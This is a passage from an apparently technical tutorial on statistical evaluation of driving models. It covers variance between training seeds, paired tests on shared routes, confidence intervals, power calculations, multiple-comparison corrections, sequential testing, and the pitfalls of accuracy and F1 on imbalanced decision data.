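An experiment in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) shows how much the result can change even when a team trains several models. Tetteh and Fleming trained driving models by reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error instead of imitating an expert. The seed can have an especially large effect here because the model's own driving produces its training data, so an early lucky or unlucky drive changes what the model learns from next.

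The baseline earns a reward for progress and has a budget of 25 cost points per drive for collisions and similar events. The new method adds a small reward when CLIP, a network that matches images with text, rates the view as similar to descriptions of good driving. The main measure is the catastrophe rate, the share of drives with more than 100 cost points, four times the budget.

Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of models to test an adjustment to this reward. The adjustment never took effect in MetaDrive, so they accidentally repeated the original experiment. The number of trained models is in brackets.

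| Setting | First set | Second set | Difference in points | Range of single models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.7% (3) | 25.2% (5) | −7.5 | 8–50% |
| Medium | 28.0% (5) | 21.2% (5) | −6.8 | 6–44% |
| Hard | 19.4% (10) | 27.6% (5) | +8.2 | 0–48% |

Every model drove the same 50 scenarios with fixed traffic and made no random choices in the test, so most of this variation should come from training. As with runs in CARLA, a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same result in training. Four seeds appear in both Hard sets, and the average catastrophe rates for those four still differ by 11.5 points between the sets.

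The paper's main positive result is that the new method reduced the catastrophe rate on Hard from 31.6% to 19.4%, a gain of 12.2 points. That is only about one and a half times the difference between the new method's two sets of training runs. With the second set alone, the gain would have been 4.0 points. Across all fifteen training runs of the new method, it is 9.5 points, although the baseline has only its original ten runs.

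Across individual seeds, the ten baseline models had catastrophe rates between 14% and 60%, and the ten new models had rates between 6% and 40%. Of the 100 possible pairings of a baseline model with a new one, the new model is better in 82, worse in 16 and equal in two. A team that trained each method only once could have reported anything from an improvement of 54 percentage points to a deterioration of 26.

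Ten training runs per method support the direction of the Hard result reasonably well. The new method did better on nine of ten matched seeds, and the paper's 95% interval for the gain runs from 3.2 to 21.8 points. Tetteh and Fleming treat the size of the gain as imprecise. The gain also doesn't extend to the other settings. On Easy, all three seeds did worse with the new method, and the average catastrophe rate rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. Part of the gain on Hard may come from models that hardly drive, since 28.6% of the new method's drives had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% for the baseline. Most of these drives by the new method came from two of the ten training seeds.

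Matching the seeds didn't make the comparison more precise. Subtracting the two methods' results cancels seed-to-seed variation only if a seed that helps one method tends to help the other, but across the ten Hard seeds the correlation between their catastrophe rates is about −0.3. Most likely, the extra reward changes the training from the start, so the same random numbers no longer produce similar models.

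### How to divide the effort between trainings and runs

A simple model of the score shows why repeated runs can't replace repeated trainings. The score of one run is the method's long-run average, plus a deviation that belongs to the trained model, plus a deviation that belongs to the run. Let $a$ be the standard deviation between trained models and $b$ the standard deviation between runs of the same model. If a team trains $S$ models and runs each of them $R$ times on the same fixed routes, the variance of the overall average is

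$$V = \frac{a^2}{S} + \frac{b^2}{S\,R}$$

The square root of $V$ is the standard error, the typical distance between the team's average and the method's true average on those routes. For $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, three ways of doing nine runs compare as follows:

| Design | Part from training | Part from runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, nine runs | 4.00 | 0.11 | 2.03 |
| Three models, three runs each | 1.33 | 0.11 | 1.20 |
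| Nine models, one run each | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

The error from variation between runs is the same in each case because the total number of runs is the same. Only training more models reduces the error from differences between trainings. With a single trained model, even a million runs would leave a standard error of 2.

Published margins of error often ignore the variation between training runs. A team that runs one model nine times will see a standard deviation of about 1 and may report a standard error of 1/√9 = 0.33. That is correct for that one model, but the standard error for the method is 2.03, six times as large. A team that runs three models three times each can make a similar mistake. If it treats the nine scores as independent, it will get a standard error of about 0.7 instead of 1.2, because scores from the same model all depend on the same training run. The team should average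 each model's scores first and calculate the standard error from the three averages.

Extra trainings help less when the simulator causes most of the variation. With $a = 1$ and $b = 6$, the standard errors for the three designs are 2.24, 2.08 and 2.03, so the extra trainings would hardly be worth the computation. By contrast, $b$ is zero on NAVSIM for a model that makes no random choices, so repeated runs add no information.

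The best division of a fixed budget also depends on the price of training. If one training costs $k$ times as much as one run of the benchmark, the standard error is smallest when

$$R = \frac{b}{a}\sqrt{k}$$

With $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and a training that takes as much compute as 36 runs, three runs per model is best. If training takes only four times as much compute as a run, one run per model is best. When $a$ and $b$ are unknown, the three-by-three design is a reasonable default. It gives a rough estimate of both, though three models are too few to measure $a$ well.

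### Claims about a checkpoint and claims about a method

Testing a claim about a specific checkpoint requires repeated simulation runs but no retraining. A company choosing between two trained models, for example, needs to know how those two sets of weights drive, and it doesn't matter whether one of them came from a lucky seed. The same is true of a safety test before release or a leaderboard entry.

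A team may train five models and keep the best, but it should choose on validation routes, report the score from separate test routes, and tell readers how it chose. The best of five runs of the same method will on average score about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, which would be about 7 points for CILRS in the experiment by Behl and colleagues. Codevilla and colleagues picked the best of five seeds for their CILRS results on the original CARLA benchmark. Those results fairly describe their best model but overstate what someone who trains CILRS once should expect.

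To show that a new loss, network or dataset produces better drivers, a team needs to train both the new method and the matched control several times, because chance affects the baseline's score too. If both follow the three-by-three design in the table, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 × 1.20, or 1.7 points, so a one-point gain would be well within the expected variation.

*NativeDrive* (2026) trained a model on NAVSIM with and without additional image-editing tasks, using the same three seeds each time. The best task raised the average PDM score by 0.41 points, and the score rose for every seed. A gain of this size from a single training run would mean little, since TransFuser's score on the same benchmark varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.56. Gains for all three seeds are better evidence, but they would still occur one time in eight if the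 task had no effect and each seed were equally likely to show a gain or a loss.

Differences in open-loop results need the same care. *MOVER* (2026) uses three training seeds for its closed-loop comparison and warns against interpreting differences of a few millimetres between nuScenes models trained only once.

### When a model is too expensive to retrain

For a model that takes as much compute to train as PARA-Drive, training three seeds and three more of a matched control would take 1,440 GPU-days, more than many university groups have available. The simplest solution is for a team to claim only that its checkpoint outscored the baseline's over several evaluation runs, and to state that it trained each model once.

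A team that wants to make a claim about the method can use a smaller network or less data and train several seeds with and without the change. This gives direct evidence about the small version, but it supports the full-size result only if the change works the same way at both sizes. The spread between seeds may also differ. In the experiment by Behl and colleagues, simplifying the input images more than halved the spread of the average success rate.

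Another option is to train the compute-heavy part, the image network, once and repeat only the last stage, such as the planner, with several seeds. If the new idea is in the planner, this tests it fairly directly. But all the resulting models share the same image network, so their spread leaves out the variation from training that network and usually understates the variation between full training runs. Several checkpoints from one training run can show the kind of instability that Klingner and colleagues found, but they share starting weights and early training, so they don't count as separate runs.

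Finally, a team can compare its gain with the spread that others have measured for similar models on the same benchmark. Jaeger and colleagues found a spread of 1 to 9 points between seeds for versions of TransFuser, so luck is a plausible explanation if a new model of that kind gains two points in a single training run. A 30-point gain would be hard to explain by the seed alone, though it could still come from different data or a different controller. This comparison is only a rough guide, because a new method may vary more or less between seeds than the older ones.

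## How many runs are enough, and how should the uncertainty be reported?

Suppose two trained models each drive Bench2Drive's 220 routes once. Model A succeeds on 154 routes (70.0%) and model B on 163 (74.1%). The gain of 4.1 percentage points is a difference of only nine routes.

### Testing the gain

The simplest test treats the two results as independent samples, as if each model had driven its own random selection of 220 routes. A success rate $p$ measured on $n$ routes then has a standard error of

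$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which comes to 3.1 points for A and 3.0 for B. The standard error of the difference is √(3.1² + 3.0²) = 4.3 points, slightly more than the gain itself. If A and B were equally good, a gap of at least 4.1 points in one direction or the other would turn up in about 34% of such comparisons. This percentage is the p-value, written p = 0.34. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

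But A and B drove the same routes. Some routes are easy for both models and some defeat both, and neither kind helps to decide which model is better. McNemar's test, a paired comparison, uses only the routes on which one model succeeded and the other failed. Suppose B alone succeeded on 20 routes and A alone on 11. If the models were equally good, each of these 31 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 11:

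$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{11}\binom{31}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{31} = 0.15$$

The same success rates could come from 10 routes on which only B succeeded and one on which only A did. Then p = 2 × (1 + 11)/2¹¹ = 0.012.

| Analysis | Standard error of the gain | 95% interval for the gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 4.3 points | −4.3 to 12.5 | 0.34 |
| Same routes, 20 against 11 | 2.5 points | −0.8 to 9.0 | 0.15 |
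| Same routes, 10 against 1 | 1.5 points | 1.2 to 7.0 | 0.012 |

A table of success rates would be the same in all three cases, so readers can't run the paired test unless the team publishes the results for each route. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot control, uses this exact sum when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and a standard approximation otherwise. With 31 disagreements, both methods give 0.15.

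McNemar's test doesn't account for how much results vary when models are rerun or retrained. TransFuser++'s infractions changed between runs on 96 of these 220 routes, so a second run of A and B could easily turn 20 against 11 into 17 against 13, for which p is 0.58. We can't tell how likely that is from one run per model. Because the test ignores retraining, even p = 0.012 would be evidence only that this trained copy of B drives better than this trained copy of A.

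Pairing also fails if something else changes between the two runs. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on robot learning, cites a case in which a robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then in 0 of 8 from the same starting positions after an unrelated change to the lab. The paper's own experiments therefore alternate between the models within one session. The equivalent in CARLA is to alternate them on the same machine, since the machine's load affects the results of the drives.

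### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

TransFuser scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4 on NAVSIM with three training seeds, an average of 83.9. A paper could correctly report any of three different plus-or-minus figures after that average.

The standard deviation, 0.56, describes how far a single trained model typically lies from the average. Training more models gives a better estimate of it but doesn't make it smaller. The standard error, 0.56/√3 = 0.32, describes how far the average of three models typically lies from the method's true average, and it shrinks with more models. The 95% confidence interval is 83.9 ± 1.38, or 82.5 to 85.3.

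With hundreds of results, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean. With only three seeds, the standard deviation is poorly estimated, so the t-distribution gives a larger multiplier of 4.30, and the interval extends 4.30/√3 = 2.48 standard deviations on each side. This falls to 1.24 with five seeds, 0.72 with ten and 0.37 with thirty. Going from three seeds to five halves the interval, so the fourth and fifth seeds are an unusually good use of computing time.

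"83.9 ± 0.3" and "83.9 ± 1.4" can thus describe the same three results, and readers have to guess what the ± means if a paper doesn't define it. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends 95% intervals as the default and, for a claim that one system beats another, the interval of the difference. Separate intervals can mislead because they can overlap for most of their length even when the gain is significant. In the 220-route example, A's interval runs from 64% to 76% and B's from 68% to 80%, but the gain is significant if the paired result is 10 against 1.

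### Bootstrap and permutation tests

These formulas suit success rates and averages of fairly evenly spread numbers. Driving scores on single routes are lopsided, with many at 100 and the rest scattered far below. The bootstrap does not require scores to follow a particular distribution. A program draws 220 routes at random from the 220 with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then calculates the gain from both models' scores on those same routes. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the gains form the interval.

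A permutation test produces a p-value by shuffling scores between the two models. If the models were equally good, it wouldn't matter which score on a route belonged to which model, so the test randomly decides on each route whether to swap them. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the fraction of shuffles in which the gap between the models is at least as large as the real one. When each route is scored only as a success or failure, this is equivalent to the exact McNemar test.

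Both methods misstate the uncertainty if the program draws the wrong unit. Krishnamachari describes a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and calculates a tiny standard error from a million observations. The packets share one random seed and one network layout, so the student has only one observation, a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication. If a team treats the 1,980 Bench2Drive drives from a three-by-three design as independent, a success rate of 70% gets a standard error of 1.0 point. If repeated drives on a route always ended the same way, the correct standard error for routes of this kind would be 3.1 points.

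The right unit depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the program should draw |
|---|---|
| This trained model is better on these exact routes | runs |
| This trained model is better on routes of this kind | routes, keeping all runs of a route together |
| This method is better on these exact routes | training seeds, keeping all runs of a trained model together |
| This method is better on routes of this kind | training seeds and routes |

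*Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) shows how to report uncertainty when only part of it has been measured. It averages each test case's result over the training seeds, bootstraps over the test cases, and states that its intervals apply only to the seeds it trained. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), a large study of robot arms, likewise states that its uncertainty estimates describe individual trained models and omit the randomness of training.

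Results on different routes can also be correlated, because a model that can't merge, for example, will probably fail several merging routes. If results on the five routes for each traffic situation have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large as for uncorrelated routes, and the standard error in the 20-against-11 case rises from 2.5 to 3.4 points. Drawing whole situations instead of single routes accounts for this. The problem is stronger in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, because each job starts from the state the last one left behind. *HolidayFactory 1.0* recommends counting runs instead of jobs, or modelling the dependence between jobs. The same advice applies to frames and scenes cut from one recorded drive.

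For claims about new objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot-hand research, treats the number of objects as the sample size, however many times the robot tried each one. By the same logic, the sample size for a claim about driving in unfamiliar towns is the number of towns. *Dreaming Across Towns* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2026) reports intervals over five training seeds for two unfamiliar CARLA towns, with average success rates of 36.6% and 85.6%. The intervals reflect the variation from retraining, but with a 49-point gap between the towns, they are little help in predicting the success rate in a third.

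### What three seeds can show

If a team trains its baseline and its new method with the same three seeds, the new method has a one-in-eight chance of winning all three comparisons even if the two methods are equally good. The same was true of *NativeDrive*'s three gains. A two-sided sign test also includes the chance of three losses, which is equally likely, so p is 0.25. Five wins out of five give p = 0.0625, and it takes six out of six to get below 0.05, with p = 0.031.

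Unlike the sign test, a t-interval takes the size of the gains into account, but it assumes that the gains follow a normal distribution. Gains of 3, 4 and 5 points give an interval from 1.5 to 6.5, while gains of 1, 4 and 7 points, with the same average, give an interval from −3.5 to 11.5.

The choice of test can determine whether a gain appears statistically significant. In *When +1% Is Not Enough*, Du (2025) trained image and text classifiers with and without small changes to the training, using three matched seeds per comparison. In one comparison, the text classifier improved by 1.03 points. A t-test that ignored the matching gave p = 0.003, and a bootstrap interval ran from 0.76 to 1.20, but a permutation test on the same three differences gave p = 0.24.

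The permutation test could not have produced a significant result. Three differences allow only eight combinations of signs, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.25, and Du's 0.24 comes from sampling those combinations at random. The bootstrap has the opposite problem, because it indicates an improvement too easily. Whenever all three seeds improve, every average of values drawn from the three differences is positive, so the interval excludes zero. Krishnamachari warns that bootstrap intervals become too narrow with fewer than about eight units and prefers the t-interval in that case.

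Du recommends claiming a significant gain only if the interval and the permutation test agree. No gain from three seeds can meet this rule, however large. Du accepts this as a guard against overclaiming and expects the rule to detect moderate gains with five or more seeds, but even an improvement on all five of five seeds is not significant at the 0.05 level. The experiment also can't show that the t-test produces false positives, because its only comparisons without a real change trained the same model twice from the same seed, and the difference was exactly zero.

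*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) provides better evidence of false alarms. It trained one method ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed, and split the results into two groups of five. The groups differed at p = 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so some splits will show a striking difference, but a researcher who had trained only those two groups, under two different method names, would have concluded that one method was better.

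### How many runs to plan for

A team can estimate the number of runs it needs before it starts. It has to choose the smallest gain it wants to detect, $d$, and estimate the standard deviation of the results, $s$. For a test at the 5% level that detects a gain of that size 80% of the time (its "power"), each model needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7\,s^2}{d^2}$$

independent results. If scores vary between trained models with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a gain of 2 points takes 16 trainings per model. A gain of 1 point takes 63, because halving the gain quadruples the number. When a team runs each trained model several times, $s$ is the standard deviation of the models' average scores, which the formula in the last section splits into a part from training and a part from runs.

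Because the rule uses the normal distribution, it underestimates how many trainings are needed when that number is small. For a gain of 4 points in the same example, it gives four trainings per model, but a t-test with four per model would detect the gain only about two times in three. Detecting it 80% of the time takes six per model. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that error rates can also be wrong when the data violate the test's assumptions.

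A poor estimate of $s$ is a bigger problem. After a pilot study with three seeds, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to more than six times it. The required number of runs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so an experiment planned with 16 training runs could need hundreds. Krishnamachari suggests a pilot of about ten seeds and regards ten as the practical minimum for the experiment itself, far more than most driving papers use.

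For matched pairs, the rule becomes about $8s^2/d^2$ pairs, where $s$ is now the standard deviation of the differences. Pairing greatly reduces the number of runs needed if the two models' results rise and fall together. But in Tetteh and Fleming's experiment with training seeds, the correlation was about −0.3, so pairing would have required 30% more training runs than an unpaired test.

Routes usually pair much better than seeds. For a gain of 4.1 points, at the same level and power, the 220-route example gives these requirements:

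| Design | Routes needed |
|---|---|
| Each model drives its own routes | about 1,890 per model |
| Same routes, disagreement on 14% (20 against 11) | about 650 |
| Same routes, disagreement on 5% (10 against 1) | about 230 |

When two models disagree on 14% of the routes, a paired comparison on Bench2Drive with one run of each model can reliably detect only gains of about 7 points or more. The reduction in sample size from pairing is typical. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared language models on shared questions and found that unpaired tests needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as paired ones.

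Success rates measured on small subsets are much more uncertain. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, calculates that a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way with 10 trials and by about 10 points with 100. A 30% success rate on Dev10's ten routes could therefore come from anything between a nearly useless model and a middling one.

### Many comparisons at once

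Papers usually make more than one comparison. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level between equally good models, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Suppose a team tests five components of its model and gets the p-values in the first column below. The Bonferroni correction sets the limit for every p-value at 0.05 divided by the number of tests, here 0.01. Holm's method applies that limit only to the smallest p-value, then relaxes it for each larger one and stops at the first that fails. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The looser Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts every result up to the largest p-value that meets its limit, and is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results below 5%.

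| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

One component passes under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm's method has the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never accepts fewer results, so simplicity is the main reason to prefer Bonferroni. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) uses Holm's method for paired comparisons of driving models. A claim that B beats A on all of several benchmarks needs no correction, because every test must pass for the claim to hold.

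A breakdown of Bench2Drive results by traffic situation can suggest where a model is weak, but with one run on each of five routes per situation, it can't establish a difference in any one situation. Even if one model wins on all five routes, p = 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold before any correction for multiple comparisons.

Leaderboards also involve many comparisons, since ten models form 45 pairs. Kotawala examined the top ten language models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring ranks were too small for a test of that size to detect reliably. That number rose to six when Kotawala accounted for correlation between questions on the same subject. Bench2Drive ranks driving models on only 220 routes. The TRI LBM Team marks its results with letters, and models that share a letter are statistically indistinguishable. This is better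 than a numbered ranking, which can imply differences that the data don't support.

Corrections for multiple comparisons only account for the tests that a team counts. A team that checks driving score, success rate and collisions, then highlights whichever came out best in its abstract, has made three comparisons even if it reports only one p-value. Krishnamachari recommends naming one primary measure before the experiment and reporting the others regardless of how they turn out.

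### The best of several runs

Reporting the best of several runs inflates the result by the amounts in this table if scores are normally distributed. The last two columns assume standard deviations of 1 and 5 points, at the low end of the variation that LEAD's developers report for repeated runs.

| Runs tried | Average inflation in standard deviations | Bench2Drive | Longest6 v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
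| 3 | 0.85 | 0.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.2 points | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.5 points | 7.7 points |

Reporting each model's best run still favors the less stable model, even when the baseline gets the same number of attempts. Suppose two models both average 60 points, one with a standard deviation of 2 and the other of 6. Their best runs out of five will average 62.3 and 67.0, so the less stable model will seem almost five points better.

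Selection can also happen route by route. Teams have to repeat some drives because simulators crash. If a team also repeats drives that merely went badly and keeps the better result, a route with a 50% chance of success gets a 75% chance. With 40 such routes on Bench2Drive, the success rate rises by 4.5 points, more than B's lead over A. Krishnamachari advises writing down the rule for excluding runs before seeing any results and reporting how many runs it removed. If the driving model caused the simulator to crash, the run should be counted as a failure.

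Significance testing also selects lucky results, so a significant gain from an underpowered experiment is a poor guide to the size of the true gain. In the last section's example, with three trained models per method and three runs of each, the difference had a standard error of 1.7 points. A gain must reach about 3.3 points to be significant, even by the lenient normal rule. If the true gain is 1 point, any significant gain will overstate it at least threefold.

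### Significant gains that don't matter

With enough runs, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. A gain of 0.2 points with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.3 is almost certainly real, but it is probably too small to matter to anyone choosing a driving model.

The 0.05 threshold is also more arbitrary than it looks, because two versions of the same test can put the same result on opposite sides of it. Kotawala gives the example of two language models whose scores differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. One standard version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.049 and the exact version gives p = 0.054.

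It helps to decide beforehand how large a gain would matter, then compare the whole interval with that figure. Suppose a team cares about gains of at least 2 points. In the 20-against-11 case, the interval from −0.8 to 9.0 is compatible with a small loss, no difference or a large gain, so the experiment hasn't settled the question. In the 10-against-1 case, the interval from 1.2 to 7.0 makes a gain very likely but leaves open whether it reaches 2 points.

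The same method works for claims that a cheaper model is as good as an expensive one. A p-value of 0.4 doesn't support this claim, because a very small experiment would give high p-values for almost any pair of models. Krishnamachari recommends setting a margin in advance and claiming equivalence only if the entire interval lies inside it. With a margin of 2 points, an interval from −1.1 to 1.4 supports equivalence, but one from −0.8 to 9.0 doesn't because it extends beyond the margin. Many statements that removing a component "makes no difference" would fail this check.

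Krishnamachari also recommends that papers report the size of the gain first and the test result last. For the example, the report could read: "B succeeded on 163 of 220 routes and A on 154, a gain of 4.1 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 9.0, paired by route; one trained model and one run each; exact McNemar p = 0.15)."

### When repeated runs cost too much

The usual objection to repeated runs is the time they take. At five minutes per drive, one pass through Bench2Drive takes 18 hours on a single simulator. Testing three trained copies of each of two models, three times per copy, takes 330 hours, or about two weeks, not counting training. A small group might reasonably prefer to spend that time improving its model.

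This problem is worse for researchers who test physical robots, since someone has to reset the scene after every trial. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, surveyed 13 recent papers and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition were typical, and that none of the papers following standard practice reported confidence intervals or paired tests. The TRI LBM Team, which ran 50 trials per task on real robots and usually 200 in simulation, saw a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". Proper tests take time and effort, but without them researchers may build on gains that don't exist.

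Pairing is the least demanding remedy, since running both models on the same routes takes no extra time. Another is to stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, but an ordinary significance test used this way gives too many false alarms. A team that checks for p < 0.05 at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first success has a false-alarm rate of about 14%. Adding runs after a disappointing result and testing again also raises the false-alarm rate.

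Sequential tests allow a team to check the results repeatedly as trials come in. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed one called STEP in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*. The user sets a maximum number of trials, and STEP spreads the permitted 5% risk of a false alarm over them. In one comparison, a robot folded a towel in 56% of trials with one model and 92% with another, and STEP needed about 20 of the 50 trials per model to decide. In another, the success rates were 59% and 68%. STEP had not reached a decision after 100 trials per model, and the researchers estimated that a confident one would take 500. Sequential testing therefore saves time mainly when the gain is large.

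A later method, N-SCORE, is simple enough to work through by hand. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, start with an evidence score of 1 and multiply it after each pair of trials by

$$1 + \xi\,(r_B - r_A)$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two results on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method adjusts using earlier trials only. If B is no better than A, this score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The team can therefore look after every trial and stop when it reaches 20. With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, each route that only B completes multiplies the score by 1.5, each route that only A completes halves it, and the rest leave it unchanged. Ten routes against one give 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5 = 28.8, enough to conclude that B is better. Twenty against eleven give only 1.6.

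Graded results can reduce the number of trials needed. On five simulated robot tasks with a budget of 2,000 trials, STEP used 1,280 with plain success or failure, while N-SCORE used 598 with partial credit for completed steps. Both left one task undecided. Driving score is also a graded measure, but it can rank models differently from success rate, so a team should choose between them based on what it wants to know, not on which reaches significance sooner. Arkhangelskiy reports a larger reduction from comparing full distributions of completion times. This test separated two pairs of robot models with 25 to 30 trials per object, where a test of a 5-point difference in success rate would need 600 to 1,500. The two tests aren't equivalent, however, because the first can show that two models behave differently without showing which is better.

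The guarantees of STEP and N-SCORE assume independent trials, so a team should drive the routes in random order rather than one town or traffic situation at a time. Stopping once the confidence interval is narrow enough is less dependable than either method. In *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025) repeatedly ran a published risk test for automated vehicles that stops this way, and independent runs on the same driving system gave clearly different risk estimates.

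A team that can't run even a sequential test can make a weaker claim. Single runs are good enough for discarding bad ideas during development, as long as the paper doesn't present them as proof that the other ideas work. A team with computing time for 20 trainings will learn more from ten seeds each of its model and one matched control than from single trainings of 20 variants. It can also publish the result for every seed and route, so that another group can add its own seeds to the first three or, under the same test conditions, run a paired comparison on all 220 routes without rerunning the baseline.

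## When is a gain in accuracy or F1 real?

Many papers judge a driving model only by its decisions, such as keeping the lane, changing lane, braking or yielding. This test needs no simulator and can be run on thousands of recorded frames in minutes. However, those frames often cover only a few dozen manoeuvres, so there is less evidence for a gain of one percentage point than the number of frames suggests. A rule that ignores the road might also score as well as the model.

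### When one decision dominates

Suppose a test set has 10,000 frames. The driver keeps the lane in 9,200 of them, changes lane to the left in 400 and to the right in 400. A model that always predicts "keep lane" has an accuracy of 92%. Its F1 is 0.96 for keeping the lane and zero for both kinds of lane change, so its macro-F1 is 0.32.

Suppose a second model detects 320 of the 400 lane changes in each direction, but also reports a change in 700 frames where the driver kept the lane, 350 per direction. It makes slightly more mistakes than the constant answer, but it is more useful.

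| Model | Accuracy | Micro-F1 | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "keep lane" | 92.0% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Detects lane changes | 91.4% | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

A score reported only as "F1" could be any of three averages. Micro-F1 pools the counts of all classes before calculating F1. When each frame has exactly one label, every mistake is a false alarm for one class and a miss for another, so pooled precision, pooled recall and micro-F1 all equal accuracy. Macro-F1 counts every class equally. Weighted F1 weights each class's score by its number of frames, so keeping the lane counts 23 times as much as a left change.

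Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, ran this check on their own benchmark, DriveAnswer. In 161 of its test questions, a model must choose between proceeding, slowing and stopping. The reference answer is "slow" in 124 cases, "stop" in 27 and "proceed" in 10. Always answering "slow" gives 77.0% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.29. All five vision-language models they tested without further training were less accurate, and the best reached 63.4%.

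Macro-F1 can also be misleading. Another baseline in the same study used only the number of relevant road users, answering "proceed" if there were none and "slow" otherwise. It scored 82.0% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.59, twice that of the constant-answer baseline, but got every "stop" wrong. Most of the increase in macro-F1 came from eight scenes with no relevant road users. If it had answered "slow" in one of those eight, its macro-F1 would have fallen by 2.3 points and its accuracy by only 0.6. Rare classes make macro-F1 noisy, so papers should also report each class's score and number of examples.

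Some researchers avoid imbalance by discarding common cases. In *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025) did this with highD, a collection of vehicle paths that drones recorded above German motorways, keeping only as many lane-keeping samples as lane changes. This is a sensible way to train a network, but it inflates precision in the test. Suppose a model catches 96% of lane changes and raises a false alarm in 4% of lane-keeping cases. On balanced data, its precision is 0.96. On the 10,000 frames above, it would catch 768 changes and raise 368 false alarms, for a precision of 0.68.

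### Repeating the last action

Another trivial baseline, besides the constant answer, is to repeat the driver's action from the previous frame. Suppose the 10,000 frames are 0.1 seconds apart and every lane change lasts five seconds, so the 800 lane-change frames come from 16 manoeuvres. This baseline is then wrong only on the first frame of each manoeuvre and the first frame after it, 32 frames in all. It has 99.7% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.99, even though it misses the start of every lane change.

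A model can exploit this without the previous label, because the car's recent speed and sideways movement are almost as informative. The car's own motion was likewise enough for AD-MLP on nuScenes. The remedy is to have the model predict the action three seconds ahead. Repeating the current action then matches only two of the five seconds of each lane change, and the macro-F1 of this strategy falls to about 0.58. Researchers can also report a separate score for the frames in which the decision changes.

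De Cristofaro and colleagues predict whether a vehicle will cross a lane line within the next three to six seconds. Some of the vehicles are already drifting toward the line, and the inputs include sideways position and speed. The study compares three types of neural network only with one another. Comparing them with a simple rule based on sideways speed would have shown how much of their accuracy requires a network.

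### Two formulas for macro-F1

Instead of averaging the class F1 scores, some researchers average precision and recall over the classes and take the harmonic mean of those two averages. They call the result macro-F1 too. The usual version is on the left and theirs is on the right:

$$\text{averaged F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k} \qquad\qquad \text{F1 of averages} = \frac{2\bar P\bar R}{\bar P+\bar R}$$

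$K$ is the number of classes, $P_k$ and $R_k$ are the precision and recall of class $k$, and $\bar P$ and $\bar R$ are their averages. The overview *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) defines macro-F1 by the formula on the right, and *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) traces that version to at least 2009.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the F1 of averages is never lower than the averaged F1, and that the gap can approach 0.5. One of their examples can be read as a braking test with 100 frames that call for braking and 10,100 that call for keeping speed. A model answers "brake" in all but 100 of the keep-speed frames and in every braking frame. It is right in 2% of frames, and its averaged F1 is 0.02. Its F1 of averages is 0.50, because perfect recall for braking and perfect precision for keeping speed raise average recall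 and average precision to about 0.50 each.

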